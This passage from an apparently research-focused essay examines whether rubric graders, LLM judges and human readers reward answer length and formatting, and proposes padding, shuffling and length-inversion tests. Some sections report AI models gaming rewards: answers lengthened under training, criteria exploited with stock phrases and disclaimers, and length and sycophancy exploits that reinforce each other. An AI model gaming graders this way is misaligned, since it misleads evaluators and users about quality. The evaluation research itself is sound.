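The average slope is 0.058. At these slopes, the change from concise to detailed answers corresponds to an increase of very roughly 0.07 to 0.11 in rubric score, which is enough to matter on a leaderboard. Among the ten models that Zhao and colleagues ranked on the short cases, the second scored 0.453 and the fourth 0.442. At the average slope, about 200 extra characters would make up that difference. Zhao and colleagues later used the slope to adjust the models' scores for length.

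All four intervals exclude zero, so the effect doesn't depend on one model or one type of case, though its size may. On the short cases, the slope for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is nearly twice that for Qwen3.8-Max. Each line summarises only three averages, so it can't show whether the gain tapers off at greater lengths.

The judge's leniency probably explains only part of the gain. On 1,296 criteria, its verdicts agreed with the majority of three physicians about 95% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians agreed with their colleagues. But the check covered only DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to laboratory reports. Anyone repeating the test should have people regrade some answers of each length, because a judge might grade detailed answers more leniently than concise ones.

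The rubric's requirements may better explain much of the slope. Many criteria for the laboratory reports required the answer to state the medical rule it relied on and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation. An answer could reach the right conclusion about the patient and still lose these points. Across the ten models, answers earned an average of 16.5% of the points for matching evidence, compared with 77.0% for identifying the relevant findings. Asking for more detail can lead a model to state the grounds for its conclusion.

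This also limits what the three-length test can prove. As the researchers point out, the instruction changes both the number of words and the content, so the slope measures the effect of asking for detail. To measure the effect of words alone, the analyst can add a fourth version by padding the concise answer with sentences that meet no criterion, such as a restatement of the question. For example, the short sourdough answer should still score 0.80 after padding. If padding raises the score, the judge is responding to length itself, and rewriting the criteria won't help much.

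Some LLM judges do seem to reward length itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which LLM judges still gave long answers high scores after the experimenters had paired the answers with unrelated questions. An analyst can run the same check by shuffling answers among prompts. The shuffled answers should score close to zero on prompt-specific criteria, and a correlation between their scores and their lengths would be hard to defend as a reward for content.

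### When training lengthens or shortens answers

Reinforcement learning is a harsher test than these because it repeatedly changes the model in whatever way raises the score. If adding length is an easy way to gain points, answers should get longer, as they did for Mahmoud and colleagues.

They then asked the panel of three LLM judges to compare the trained medical model with the original, once with the rubric and once without it. On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel had a clear favourite both times. On 304 of these (70%), the panel favoured the trained model with the rubric and the original without it. In ratings on a 7-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The model had been trained with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge, so better grading had not solved the problem.

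The judges working without the rubric, though, were advised to score an answer that lists many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That rule is sensible for medicine, but it may have made them harder on long answers than human readers would be.

*Health-SCORE* reports the opposite outcome, with shorter answers after training. The researchers condensed physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health-data tasks into 29 general ones, and an LLM chose the relevant ones for each conversation, 11.5 on average. After training on these criteria, the model's final answers averaged 364 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 683 for the original model. A baseline trained on fixed criteria averaged 601 tokens, and a model trained on the physicians' own criteria for each conversation averaged 425.

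One of the 29 criteria is that the answer should not be "long, redundant, verbose" or full of unnecessary detail. Another is that it should not include clinical information the user did not report. Their effect is clear in an example where the user asks for a clinical note on a child's ear infection. The original model added general advice to parents and examination findings the user had never mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, and its note scored −0.25. The trained model wrote a few lines under the standard headings and scored 0.82.

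The shorter answers did not lower the model's score on an independent rubric. On the physicians' HealthBench criteria, the smaller of the two models in *Health-SCORE* scored 0.345, compared with 0.278 after training on a generic instruction to follow the user's request. So a higher rubric score does not always require a longer answer.

The cause of the shorter answers is less clear. The researchers did not test the conciseness criterion separately. They also placed the selected criteria in the model's prompt during training, so the model may partly have been following a written instruction to be brief. Training on the physicians' own criteria shortened answers too, even though HealthBench rubrics in general give about three-quarters of their weight to presence-based criteria. The tasks may explain this, because rewriting a note leaves little to add that is both new and true, and answers of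 683 tokens had plenty of room for cuts. A high share of presence-based weight can therefore suggest a risk of longer answers, but it does not reliably predict them.

A drop in answer length doesn't show that a rubric is sound either. *Health-SCORE* warns that a model can write short answers and still exploit the criteria, for example with stock phrases and needless disclaimers. Short answers can also be heavily formatted, like the clinical note with its headings.

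### Changing the formatting alone

Length and formatting are usually correlated, since a request for detail tends to produce lists and headers as well as more sentences. The correlations by type of criterion don't separate them. The "style and communication" type includes criteria such as plain, jargon-free language, which bold text can't satisfy, so its weak correlation of 0.113 with length is little evidence about the effect of formatting.

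A cleaner test is to remove the header, bullet and bold formatting from each answer without changing the words, then grade it again. If the score drops, the analyst can recompute both scores without the criteria that require structure. Any remaining difference comes from formatting affecting how the judge scores unrelated criteria.

Formatting matters most when it can make a worse answer outscore a better one. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, illustrate this with a question whose correct answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, all with equal weight. A correct answer without the requested style meets one criterion, while a wrong answer in that style meets two and scores higher.

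RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, offers a way to find such cases systematically. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer has three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown (the symbols that produce headers, lists and bold). Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt.

The same nine pairs can test a rubric. Suppose an invented rubric gives one point each for naming Canberra, for mentioning the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, and for using headings or bullets. The wrong answer names Sydney. The number of points is in brackets:

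| | Wrong, concise (0) | Wrong, detailed (1) | Wrong, detailed with markdown (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise (1) | Right answer wins | Tie | Wrong answer wins |
| Right, detailed (2) | Right answer wins | Right answer wins | Tie |
| Right, detailed with markdown (3) | Right answer wins | Right answer wins | Right answer wins |

The rubric always picks the right answer when both answers have the same style, but never when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so validating it only on pairs matched for style would miss the problem. Averaging over all nine pairs gives 67% accuracy and hides the difference, so the analyst should report accuracy separately for pairs in which the worse answer is plainer, equally elaborate or more elaborate. In this case, awarding three points for naming Canberra would make the right answer win all nine comparisons.

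Testing criteria on answers is a much better way to find bad ones than reading through them. In one experiment, *Rubrics on Trial* had an LLM add a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics, then asked other LLMs which version was better. On HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time when it compared the text of the rubrics and 91% of the time when it compared pairs of answers written to satisfy them. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 15% and 76%.

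The method also checks whether a single criterion is necessary, and this check is well suited to criteria that require formatting. A model writes the best answer it can while violating the criterion, for instance by using no headers. It then makes the smallest edit that satisfies the criterion, and a judge compares the two versions without the rubric. If the edited version is no better, the criterion is removed. However, a judge biased towards headers will approve a criterion that requires them, so the comparison is less reliable the more the judge favours formatting. Human readers could make the comparison instead, provided that they don't favour headers for their own sake.

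## Testing whether human judges reward length and formatting

The length-only baseline also depends on $h$, the share of pairs in which readers vote for the longer answer. When $h$ is high, readers may like long or heavily formatted text, the content that longer answers contain, or both.

### Counting votes for the longer answer

The simplest check uses only votes and word counts. The analyst groups the pairs of answers by their difference in length, for example under 50 words, 50 to 200 words and over 200 words, and calculates the share of votes that the longer answer won in each group. If length were unrelated to both readers' taste and answer quality, every share would be near 50%.

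Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the pairs that differ most in length. The judges may be picking whatever looks more thorough, or they may be ignoring length and valuing the extra information. A 50% win rate is also ambiguous, because a preference for length could be offsetting weaker content in the longer answers.

Average lengths are even less informative. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The averages could be this close even if readers had strong preferences about length, wanting detail on some prompts and brevity on others.

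A regression can compare answers from the same source. *GitSearch* (2026) does this for community notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading social media posts. Its system's notes were longer on average than human-written ones, and people rated them more helpful. When the regression included each note's source, length did not significantly predict the helpfulness rating (p = 0.17) or which of two notes won (p = 0.30). So people don't favour longer text in every setting, although two non-significant results can't rule out a modest effect. A stronger test requires changing the length of the answers and asking people to judge them again.

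### Thirty legal tasks, judged two ways

*JudgmentBench*, the legal study by Yang and colleagues, includes such an experiment. Its 30 tasks come from Harvey, a legal AI company whose experts also wrote the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task at three levels of quality. The prompt named six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, and set all of them to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". This gave the researchers an intended order against which to test the lawyers' judgments.

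The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no option for a tie.

Pairwise judgments matched the intended order more often than rubric scores did. Lawyers chose the higher-quality answer in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put it ahead in 54.2%, counting ties as half, a difference of 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6). After the researchers pooled the judgments for each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

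But the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. In the typical task, excellent answers were about twice as long as intermediate ones. The longer answer therefore also won 66.9% of the votes, to within a percentage point. Always picking the longer document would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did.

The same problem affects LLM judges tested on these answers. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-quality answer in 89.0% of its comparisons, which could mean that it judges legal work better than the lawyers or that it favours length more than they do.

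Sorting the lawyers' votes by length gap doesn't establish whether length influenced them. The better answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps, then 67.1%, 70.7% and 65.7% in the quarters with successively larger gaps, with no significant trend. Length may have had little influence, or the lawyers may have noticed which answer was longer but cared little by how much. The quarters also mix tasks, and an extra 600 words is a bigger change to a client email than to a long memorandum.

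### Making the weaker answer longer

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues still described controlling for surface features as future work. A later version of the paper reports a length inversion, in which the weaker answer becomes the longer one. The researchers kept each excellent answer and had the same model write a new good or intermediate answer to compare it with, using the same quality settings plus a word count. If $w_E$ and $w_B$ are the lengths of the original excellent and weaker answers, the target length was

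$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

This reverses the gap without changing its size. If the excellent answer has 2,000 words and the intermediate one has 1,000, the new intermediate answer should have 3,000. The researchers accepted the first complete answer that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent one.

Twelve of the original lawyers returned and judged 300 of these new pairs. Each new judgment has a counterpart by the same lawyer on the original pair:

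| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent answer won, original pair | Excellent answer won, lengths reversed | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

The excellent answers should have kept winning about 70% of the time if length had no effect, and their win rate should have fallen to about 30%, reversing the original result, if only length mattered. The observed rate of 43.7% lies between the two.

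Yang and colleagues turn this into an estimate with a simple model. In the original pairs, the excellent answer's win rate is 50% plus a part $L$ tied to its greater length and a part $Q$ for everything else. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of $L$ and leaves $Q$ alone:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the difference between the two win rates gives $L$, and their average minus 50% gives $Q$:

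$$L = \frac{70.3-43.7}{2} = 13.3 \text{ points}, \qquad Q = \frac{70.3+43.7}{2}-50 = 7.0 \text{ points}$$

About two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage is tied to length. The 95% intervals are 5.7 to 20.5 points for $L$ and 0.7 to 13.2 for $Q$. The data support both a length effect and a preference for the excellent answers beyond it, but how the advantage divides between the two is uncertain. The intervals account for differences between the 12 lawyers but not for similarities among judgments on the same task, so they may be too narrow.

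The equations also hold only if the new answers differ from the old ones in length alone. That is unlikely, because a language model that has to write 3,000 words instead of 1,000 may add useful analysis, or may pad and repeat itself. Let $g$ be the number of points by which these changes in quality lower the excellent answer's win rate. The second equation then becomes $p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L - g$, and the simple calculation overstates $L$ by $g/2$ and understates $Q$ by the same amount. If better analysis in the rewrites lowered the excellent answers' win rate by 6 points, $L$ would be 10.3 and $Q$ would be 10.0. If padding made the rewrites worse and raised that win rate by 6 points, $L$ would be 16.3 and $Q$ only 4.0.

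Anyone repeating the experiment could add two controls. Having the lawyers judge some unchanged pairs a second time would show whether their standards had shifted. Having them judge weaker answers regenerated at the original length would show whether regeneration alone changes the votes. Neither control would show whether the lawyers were wrong to credit length.

### Whether comparisons still beat rubrics

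The inversion weakens the case for comparisons over rubrics. Under the symmetric model, the excellent answer would win 57.0% of comparisons if both answers were the same length. That is 2.8 points above the 54.2% for rubric scores, down from 12.7. The 57.0% comes from the 300 pairs, which had a higher initial win rate than the full set. Reducing the full set's 66.9% by the same proportion, about two-thirds of its margin above 50%, gives about 55.8%. The interval for $Q$ puts the 57.0% estimate between 50.7% and 63.2%, so comparisons could be clearly better than rubrics or slightly worse.

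This calculation removes the length effect from the comparisons but not from the rubric scores. Yang and colleagues report pairwise judgments for the inverted pairs but no rubric scores for the rewritten answers. If the longer rewrites had also gained rubric points, the rubrics' 54.2% would need to be lowered too, and comparisons might keep most of their lead. Scoring the same 300 pairs with the rubrics would test this directly.

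The existing rubric scores suggest that the length effect may be smaller for rubrics than for human votes. The better answer was almost always longer, so the 54.2% is also roughly the share of pairs in which the longer answer had the higher rubric score. With $h$ at about 0.67 and $r$ at about 0.54, the length-only baseline is 51%, barely above guessing. The lawyers' preference for longer answers could therefore add almost nothing to their agreement with these rubrics.

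GPT-5.4's grades on the same rubrics show how penalties can cancel a reward for length. From intermediate to excellent answers, the average positive points rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but the average deduction rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the net score fell slightly, from 7.5 to 7.3. GPT-5.4 had instructions to deduct points for every occurrence of a fault, so a longer answer had more opportunities to lose them. Excellent answers had the higher average score on 37% of tasks with deductions and 83% without them.

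Deductions explain much less of the lawyers' own rubric scores. Removing them raised the corresponding figure only from 57% to 63%. On the same positive criterion, the lawyers gave excellent and intermediate answers the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. The rubrics may have missed real differences in quality, or the additional text may have contained little that the criteria covered.

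The correlation of 0.908 needs the same caution, because pooling turns a small tendency in individual votes into a clear ranking. Each task had an average of 17 votes per pair of quality levels. If the votes were independent and each had a 66.9% chance of favouring the better level, a majority would favour it about 93% of the time. With a 57.0% chance, a majority would do so about 72% of the time. Pooling would also amplify a pure preference for length, and on these answers that preference would produce nearly the same ranking as good judgment.

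### Votes from online forums

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) is a much larger collection of 1.3 million human preferences between answers to about 300,000 questions that call for an explanation. Some come from Chatbot Arena and from an earlier study with expert and non-expert annotators, but most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Forum users did not choose between two answers side by side, so Jahan et al. inferred a preference when a comment had a higher score than one posted before it, reasoning that the later comment had less time to collect votes.

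The researchers scored each answer in a sample of 5,074 pairs on nine qualities and fitted a logistic regression to predict the preferred answer. It was right 68% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41), while conciseness had a smaller positive weight (0.17).

The conciseness score measures lexical density, roughly the share of words that carry content. A 1,000-word answer can be as dense as a 50-word one, so the weight on conciseness doesn't necessarily mean that people prefer brief answers. The regression also has no term for length, so the weight on completeness may partly reflect a preference for longer answers.

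Relevance has a negative weight (−0.31), which the researchers suggest may be because wordy answers score well on relevance but still lose. Another possibility is that the relevance, coherence and completeness scores overlap, since an LLM assigned all three. When inputs to a regression are closely related, one can receive a negative weight even if people value it.

Jahan and colleagues also looked for verbosity bias in LLM judges by counting their disagreements with people. GPT-4o chose the longer answer when people had preferred the shorter one in 248 cases, and the reverse happened in 171, so GPT-4o chose the longer answer 77 more times than people did. These counts leave out the pairs on which GPT-4o and people agreed, so they don't show how often people chose the longer answer. The dataset is public, and that figure could be counted from all the pairs, separately for forum votes and side-by-side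 choices.

### Crowd workers and experts

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) ran an early test of whether people prefer a long, wrong answer to a short, correct one. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 words and in about 50, and planted factual or language errors in some versions, which gave 12 types of answer. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in 5,280 pairs. Another 20 people, whom the researchers call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. These 20 had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but not necessarily any special knowledge of the questions' subjects.

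Wu and Aji converted the votes into Elo ratings, which use the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Four of the 12 types show how the two groups weighed length against accuracy:

| Answer | Length | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct | about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
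| Several major factual errors | about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors | about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowd rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, a win rate of about 58%. The experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, a win rate of about 69%. Halving a correct answer's length lowered its crowd rating by 121 points, while adding major errors lowered it by only 66. The experts penalized the errors about twice as much as the lost length (270 points compared with 133).

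The short answers also had less room for detail, so a preference for the longer correct answer may have been reasonable. A second round of voting asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, the crowd rated the long correct answers 93 points above the short ones, and the experts rated them 140 points higher. Neither version had any planted errors, so the lead suggests that length made an answer seem more accurate. On helpfulness, the experts rated the long answers 229 points higher, and the crowd rated them 62 points higher.

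Wu and Aji conclude that experts were the least biased towards length overall, and they advise against relying on crowd workers. That advice needs some qualification, because the experts judged few pairs and their preference for length depended heavily on what they were asked to rate. The length inversion in *JudgmentBench* has since shown that answer length, or something that changes with it, can also sway practising lawyers judging legal work.

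The lawyers' votes also varied with experience. Those with 4 to 7 years in practice chose the higher-quality answer in 74.3% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in 55.7%. Since that answer was nearly always the longer one, the most senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, but they may also have disagreed with the prompt's description of excellence or been less consistent. Comparing experience groups on the inverted pairs would help to tell these explanations apart, though 12 lawyers are too few to split by experience.

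### Testing formatting and padding separately

The *JudgmentBench* results provide little evidence about the effect of formatting. *JudgmentBench* trained a classifier to predict the lawyers' votes from word count, several readability measures, and counts of list items and headings. It reached an AUC of 0.67, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because word count was one of the inputs, lists and headings may have contributed nothing. All the answers also followed the same formatting instructions, which called for numbered sections and liberal use of tables, so their formatting probably varied less than that of ordinary chatbot answers.

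Regressions on Arena votes can estimate formatting effects from existing data, but removing the formatting, as in the test for rubrics, isolates them better. Some readers see the original pair and others see it with one answer stripped of formatting, so that nobody guesses the purpose of the test. If that answer wins 60% of votes with formatting and 52% without, the formatting raised its win rate by 8 percentage points. This effect includes any real help the formatting gave readers in navigating the text.

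*Judging the Judges* (2026) offers a design for testing the effect of length that avoids much of the uncertainty in the legal experiment. It uses two kinds of answer pairs. An expansion pair sets an answer against a longer version that elaborates on it without adding facts. A truncation pair sets a complete answer against a shortened version with less content. A judge that responds only to length picks the longer answer in both cases, while one that responds to content picks the complete answer in truncation pairs but has no reason to favour the expanded one.

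The paper applied this test to five LLM judges. A Claude model came closest to the second pattern, choosing the complete answer in 96% of truncation pairs and slightly disfavouring the expanded answers. The same pairs would work with human readers if someone first checks that the expansions add no information.

Human readers should also have the option of a tie, which the lawyers did not have. A reader forced to choose between two answers with the same content may pick the longer one only to break the tie. If everyone did this, the longer answer would win every expansion pair, even though no reader would give up useful content for extra words.

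## Deciding whether length is a bias or part of quality

Before correcting rubric scores or votes for length, the analyst has to decide whether length is a confounder or a mediator. The regression is the same in both cases, but controlling for length removes false agreement if it is a confounder and real agreement if it is a mediator.

### Two causal structures behind the same numbers

Suppose a developer trains a model to give long answers to every question. The extra text is mostly filler, but it earns a few rubric points by chance and looks thorough to voters. The model's writing habit affects length, which affects both the rubric score and the vote. Answer quality isn't on this causal path, so length is a confounder, and controlling for it removes agreement between the score and the vote that should not count.

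Suppose one model has more medical knowledge than another, and its response includes two extra sentences about a drug interaction that the other model's response omits. The greater knowledge leads to the extra content, which affects the rubric score, the human vote and the word count. Length is a proxy for that content, so the analyst should treat it as a mediator, since controlling for it removes credit for mentioning the drug interaction.

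The two structures can produce the same correlations. In an example of the first, length correlates at 0.60 with rubric scores and 0.70 with human ratings, and nothing else links scores to ratings. In an example of the second, content has those correlations, and word count tracks content perfectly. In both, scores and ratings correlate at 0.42, and controlling for length lowers this to zero. Zero is the right answer only in the first case, but an analyst can't tell from the correlations which case applies.

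Word count rarely tracks content perfectly. If the two correlate at 0.80, controlling for length lowers the correlation between rubric scores and human preference from 0.42 to 0.21, which removes half of the real agreement. Epidemiologists call this error overadjustment. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly adjusts for the mediator itself.

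Overadjustment can also make an effect look larger. Smit and colleagues simulate a population in which education lowers the risk of breast cancer by discouraging smoking but still raises it by 2 percentage points overall. After adjustment for smoking, the increase appears to be 13 points. Something similar could happen if a better model's extra content won votes while its length tired readers. Adjusting for length would then make the model look better than readers find it.

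In logistic regressions such as the Bradley-Terry model, coefficients can change when the analyst adds any input that predicts the votes, even one that is neither a confounder nor a mediator. A change in the systems' estimated strengths after adding length therefore does not prove that length had distorted them.

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounder in the training of reward models. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) treat it as an "undesirable" mediator between the model and the judge's preference, and they want to remove its effect. Whether a mediator is undesirable depends on what the score is for, so no regression can establish it.

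### The case for length as quality

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* provides the best evidence that a rubric can reward coverage without rewarding length. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and the same six configurations graded the answers. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored almost the same on average (0.875 against 0.868).

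The paper calls this an aggregation reversal, also known as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are averaged. A small invented example shows how it can arise. Two writers each answer the same question three times, covering two, three or all four of the rubric's criteria:

| Criteria covered | Score | Terse writer | Wordy writer |
|---|---|---|---|
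| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 100 characters | 230 characters |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 150 characters | 345 characters |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 200 characters | 460 characters |
| Average | 0.75 | 150 characters | 345 characters |

Across all six answers, length and score have a rank correlation of 0.48, but only because each writer needs more characters to cover more criteria, and covering more criteria raises the score. In every row, the wordy writer uses 2.3 times as many characters as the other writer to earn the same score, so the two writers have the same average score.

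Luna's results fit this explanation. With more reasoning effort, its average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 while its answers stayed about the same length. At high effort, its 234-character answers outscored Sonnet's 538-character answers by 0.055.

The table also shows how the exam study can be consistent with *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, which found higher scores for longer medical answers even after adjusting for the model that wrote them. That adjustment compares answers from the same model, and among those answers coverage increases with length.

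The exam study has limits that matter for most rubrics. Sixteen of the 24 questions had an official answer, and the judges' grading depended mostly on it. On the twelve questions used to test this, removing the official answer as well as the criteria lowered the judges' reliability from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074. The length comparison covers only grading with the full rubric, so it provides little evidence about tasks with no official answer. It also provides little evidence about long prose, because the six configurations' essays scored within 0.04 of one another. Since no human marked any of the answers, the study can't show whether readers would have valued the extra characters.

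Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, analysed the scores that trained human raters had given 2,389 English essays by German and Swiss students. After accounting for the students' English proficiency and background, length explained another 24% of the variation in scores. The raters may have been too impressed by length, or length may have reflected something the proficiency measures missed, such as the ability to develop an argument in 30 minutes.

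In a second study, 84 trainee teachers marked essays chosen so that length was unrelated to the trained raters' scores. The trainees gave the longer essays lower marks. Among essays that the raters had scored 2 out of 5, the trainees gave the short ones an average of 2.33 and the long ones 1.49. If the raters were right, the trainees undervalued length. But if the raters had overvalued length, a long essay with a score of 2 was worse than a short one with the same score, and the trainees were right to mark it lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues prefer the first explanation but acknowledge the second.

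Rubric validation has the same problem, because agreement with people can't settle whether length deserves credit when their own response to length is in doubt. Whether it deserves credit may also depend on the task. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that an argumentative essay needs room, whereas readers expect an email to be short.

### The case for length as bias

The clearest evidence of bias comes from a padding experiment. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and made them longer without adding any assessment of the papers. They repeated headings and summaries, wrote out multiple-choice ratings in words and copied in the papers' abstracts, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. Each of 458 experienced reviewers then rated one review, either original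 or padded, on a 7-point scale. The originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29.

Scoring separate criteria did not prevent the bias. Padding the review raised its rating for covering all the required aspects by 0.83 on a 5-point scale, the largest rise on any criterion, although the padding covered nothing new. A narrow criterion such as "mentions mould" should be harder to inflate than a general one about coverage, because the grader has to find a particular statement.

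The experiment is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled what the extra words contained. But nobody saw both versions, so it doesn't show that padding would win a side-by-side vote. The evaluators also had not reviewed these papers before, and a copied abstract may have saved them some effort.

Longer text can also make a claim seem more likely to be true. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 179 people read LLM explanations of different lengths and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. Most participants had little expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, so specialists might be harder to sway. But many people who vote on chatbot answers also lack expertise, because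 they asked about something they didn't know.

Votes may also understate the extra work a long answer creates for someone who has to find the useful part and act on it. A voter can skim two answers and pick the one that looks more thorough. At 240 words a minute, the 487 words of padding in an average review take about two minutes to read.

### Desirability and information mass

Padding and useful detail both add words, so a theory of length bias has to distinguish them. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that the quality an annotator sees in an answer has two parts:

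$$\text{quality} \propto \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}$$

Desirability is the probability that the annotator accepts the answer. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. The researchers estimate it with conditional entropy, which measures how much information the answer adds given the instruction, so repeating a paragraph adds almost nothing to it.

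They tested desirability and information mass separately, using GPT-4 to write and judge the answers. To vary desirability, they kept information mass roughly constant and asked for answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail. Each kind won fewer than half of its comparisons with GPT-4's ordinary answers. So did ordinary answers pasted three times in a row, so extra words alone didn't raise the win rate. To vary information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers. The concise ones won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones 65.8%.

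Another test asked GPT-4 for answers in five ranges of length and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average length | Conditional entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 363.6 | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 414.4 | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 434.8 | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 447.5 | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 456.3 | 67.0% |

Entropy rises throughout, but the win rate falls in the last row. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, and that this loss of desirability outweighs the added information.

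People responded to detail in much the same way as GPT-4. When 25 people judged the answers, concise ones won 10.8% of comparisons and detailed ones won 61.6%. When the opposing answer came from the same length range, the figures were 29.6% and 56.0%. Matching the lengths removed about half of the concise answers' deficit. This doesn't prove bias, because shorter opposing answers also contain less information, and readers may have preferred the original ones for their extra information.

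The padded peer reviews succeeded where the pasted answers failed, probably because judges could not see the repetition as easily. Three identical copies are obvious next to a single one, whereas Goldberg and colleagues spread their padding through a review that evaluators never saw beside the original. A validation that tests only crude repetition could therefore miss the padding that real models produce.

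The split has weaknesses as a definition of quality. Conditional entropy counts both the unrequested bread recipe and the warning about mould in the sourdough answer as information. A false claim can add information too, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* documents judges choosing the more informative answer when it is wrong. Desirability covers whatever makes an annotator accept an answer, so it could include an attractive layout. Hu and colleagues list formatting among the biases they did not explore in detail.

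### Why formatting needs its own decision

Turning a paragraph into a list adds no information, but it can help the reader. A nurse following an eight-step procedure will find step five faster in a numbered list, but a header would not improve the 33-word sourdough answer. If the nurse's list gets a higher rubric score and readers also prefer it, that agreement reflects the list's usefulness.

Headers make an answer easier for people to scan, which can be a good reason for them to prefer it. That reason doesn't apply to an LLM judge, which doesn't scan a page. If headers raise the judge's scores for medical accuracy, the judge is biased.

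*MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, adds separate terms for length, headers, lists, bold text and citations to its Bradley-Terry model. This lets the analyst decide whether to control for each feature. Controlling for citations may remove something of value, because a clinician can check them, while bold text is harder to defend as substance. The terms still overlap with content. For example, *MedArena* counts list items, and an answer with nine items usually makes more points than one with three, so controlling for the count removes some credit for those points. Recording only whether an answer has a list would remove less of that credit.

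An analyst can test whether formatting deserves credit by giving readers the same text with and without it, asking them to find a particular fact, and recording their speed and accuracy. If readers are no faster or more accurate with the formatted version but it still wins more votes, the preference is probably about appearance.

### Choosing by purpose

If the purpose is to predict votes, the analyst should not control for length. A rubric that reflects voters' preference for long answers will predict their choices better, whether or not that preference is justified. The length-only baseline is still worth reporting next to the agreement figure.

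Leaving length uncontrolled is reasonable only while nobody optimises for the score. Dubois and colleagues recall that *AlpacaEval* originally did so because people had similar biases to the automatic judge on the data its designers analysed. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's biases in ways that people would probably not have rewarded.

An analyst who wants to measure content should remove the effect of padding but keep the effect of useful detail. Neither a regression on word count nor a penalty above a fixed target length can separate the two, so the analyst needs answers in which someone has checked whether the extra sentences are useful. Sometimes the prompt doesn't show how much detail the user wants. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length of many answers is ill-defined and that stating a length in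 the prompt removes the ambiguity. If the user asked for 100 words, a grader can then treat 300 as a fault.

A training reward needs the strictest standard, because optimisation can turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning on human feedback. But a reward that ignores length could also discourage useful detail. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a more sensible target, that length should not change the reward when correctness stays the same. The paper tests this on school mathematics, where a model can stretch a correct answer to several hundred words without making it more correct. It also notes that existing length corrections often overcorrect and harm performance.

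Removing a reward for length may also push training towards another weakness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to exploit either length bias or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also show more of the other. Developers who correct for length should therefore check whether answers have become more flattering or overconfident.

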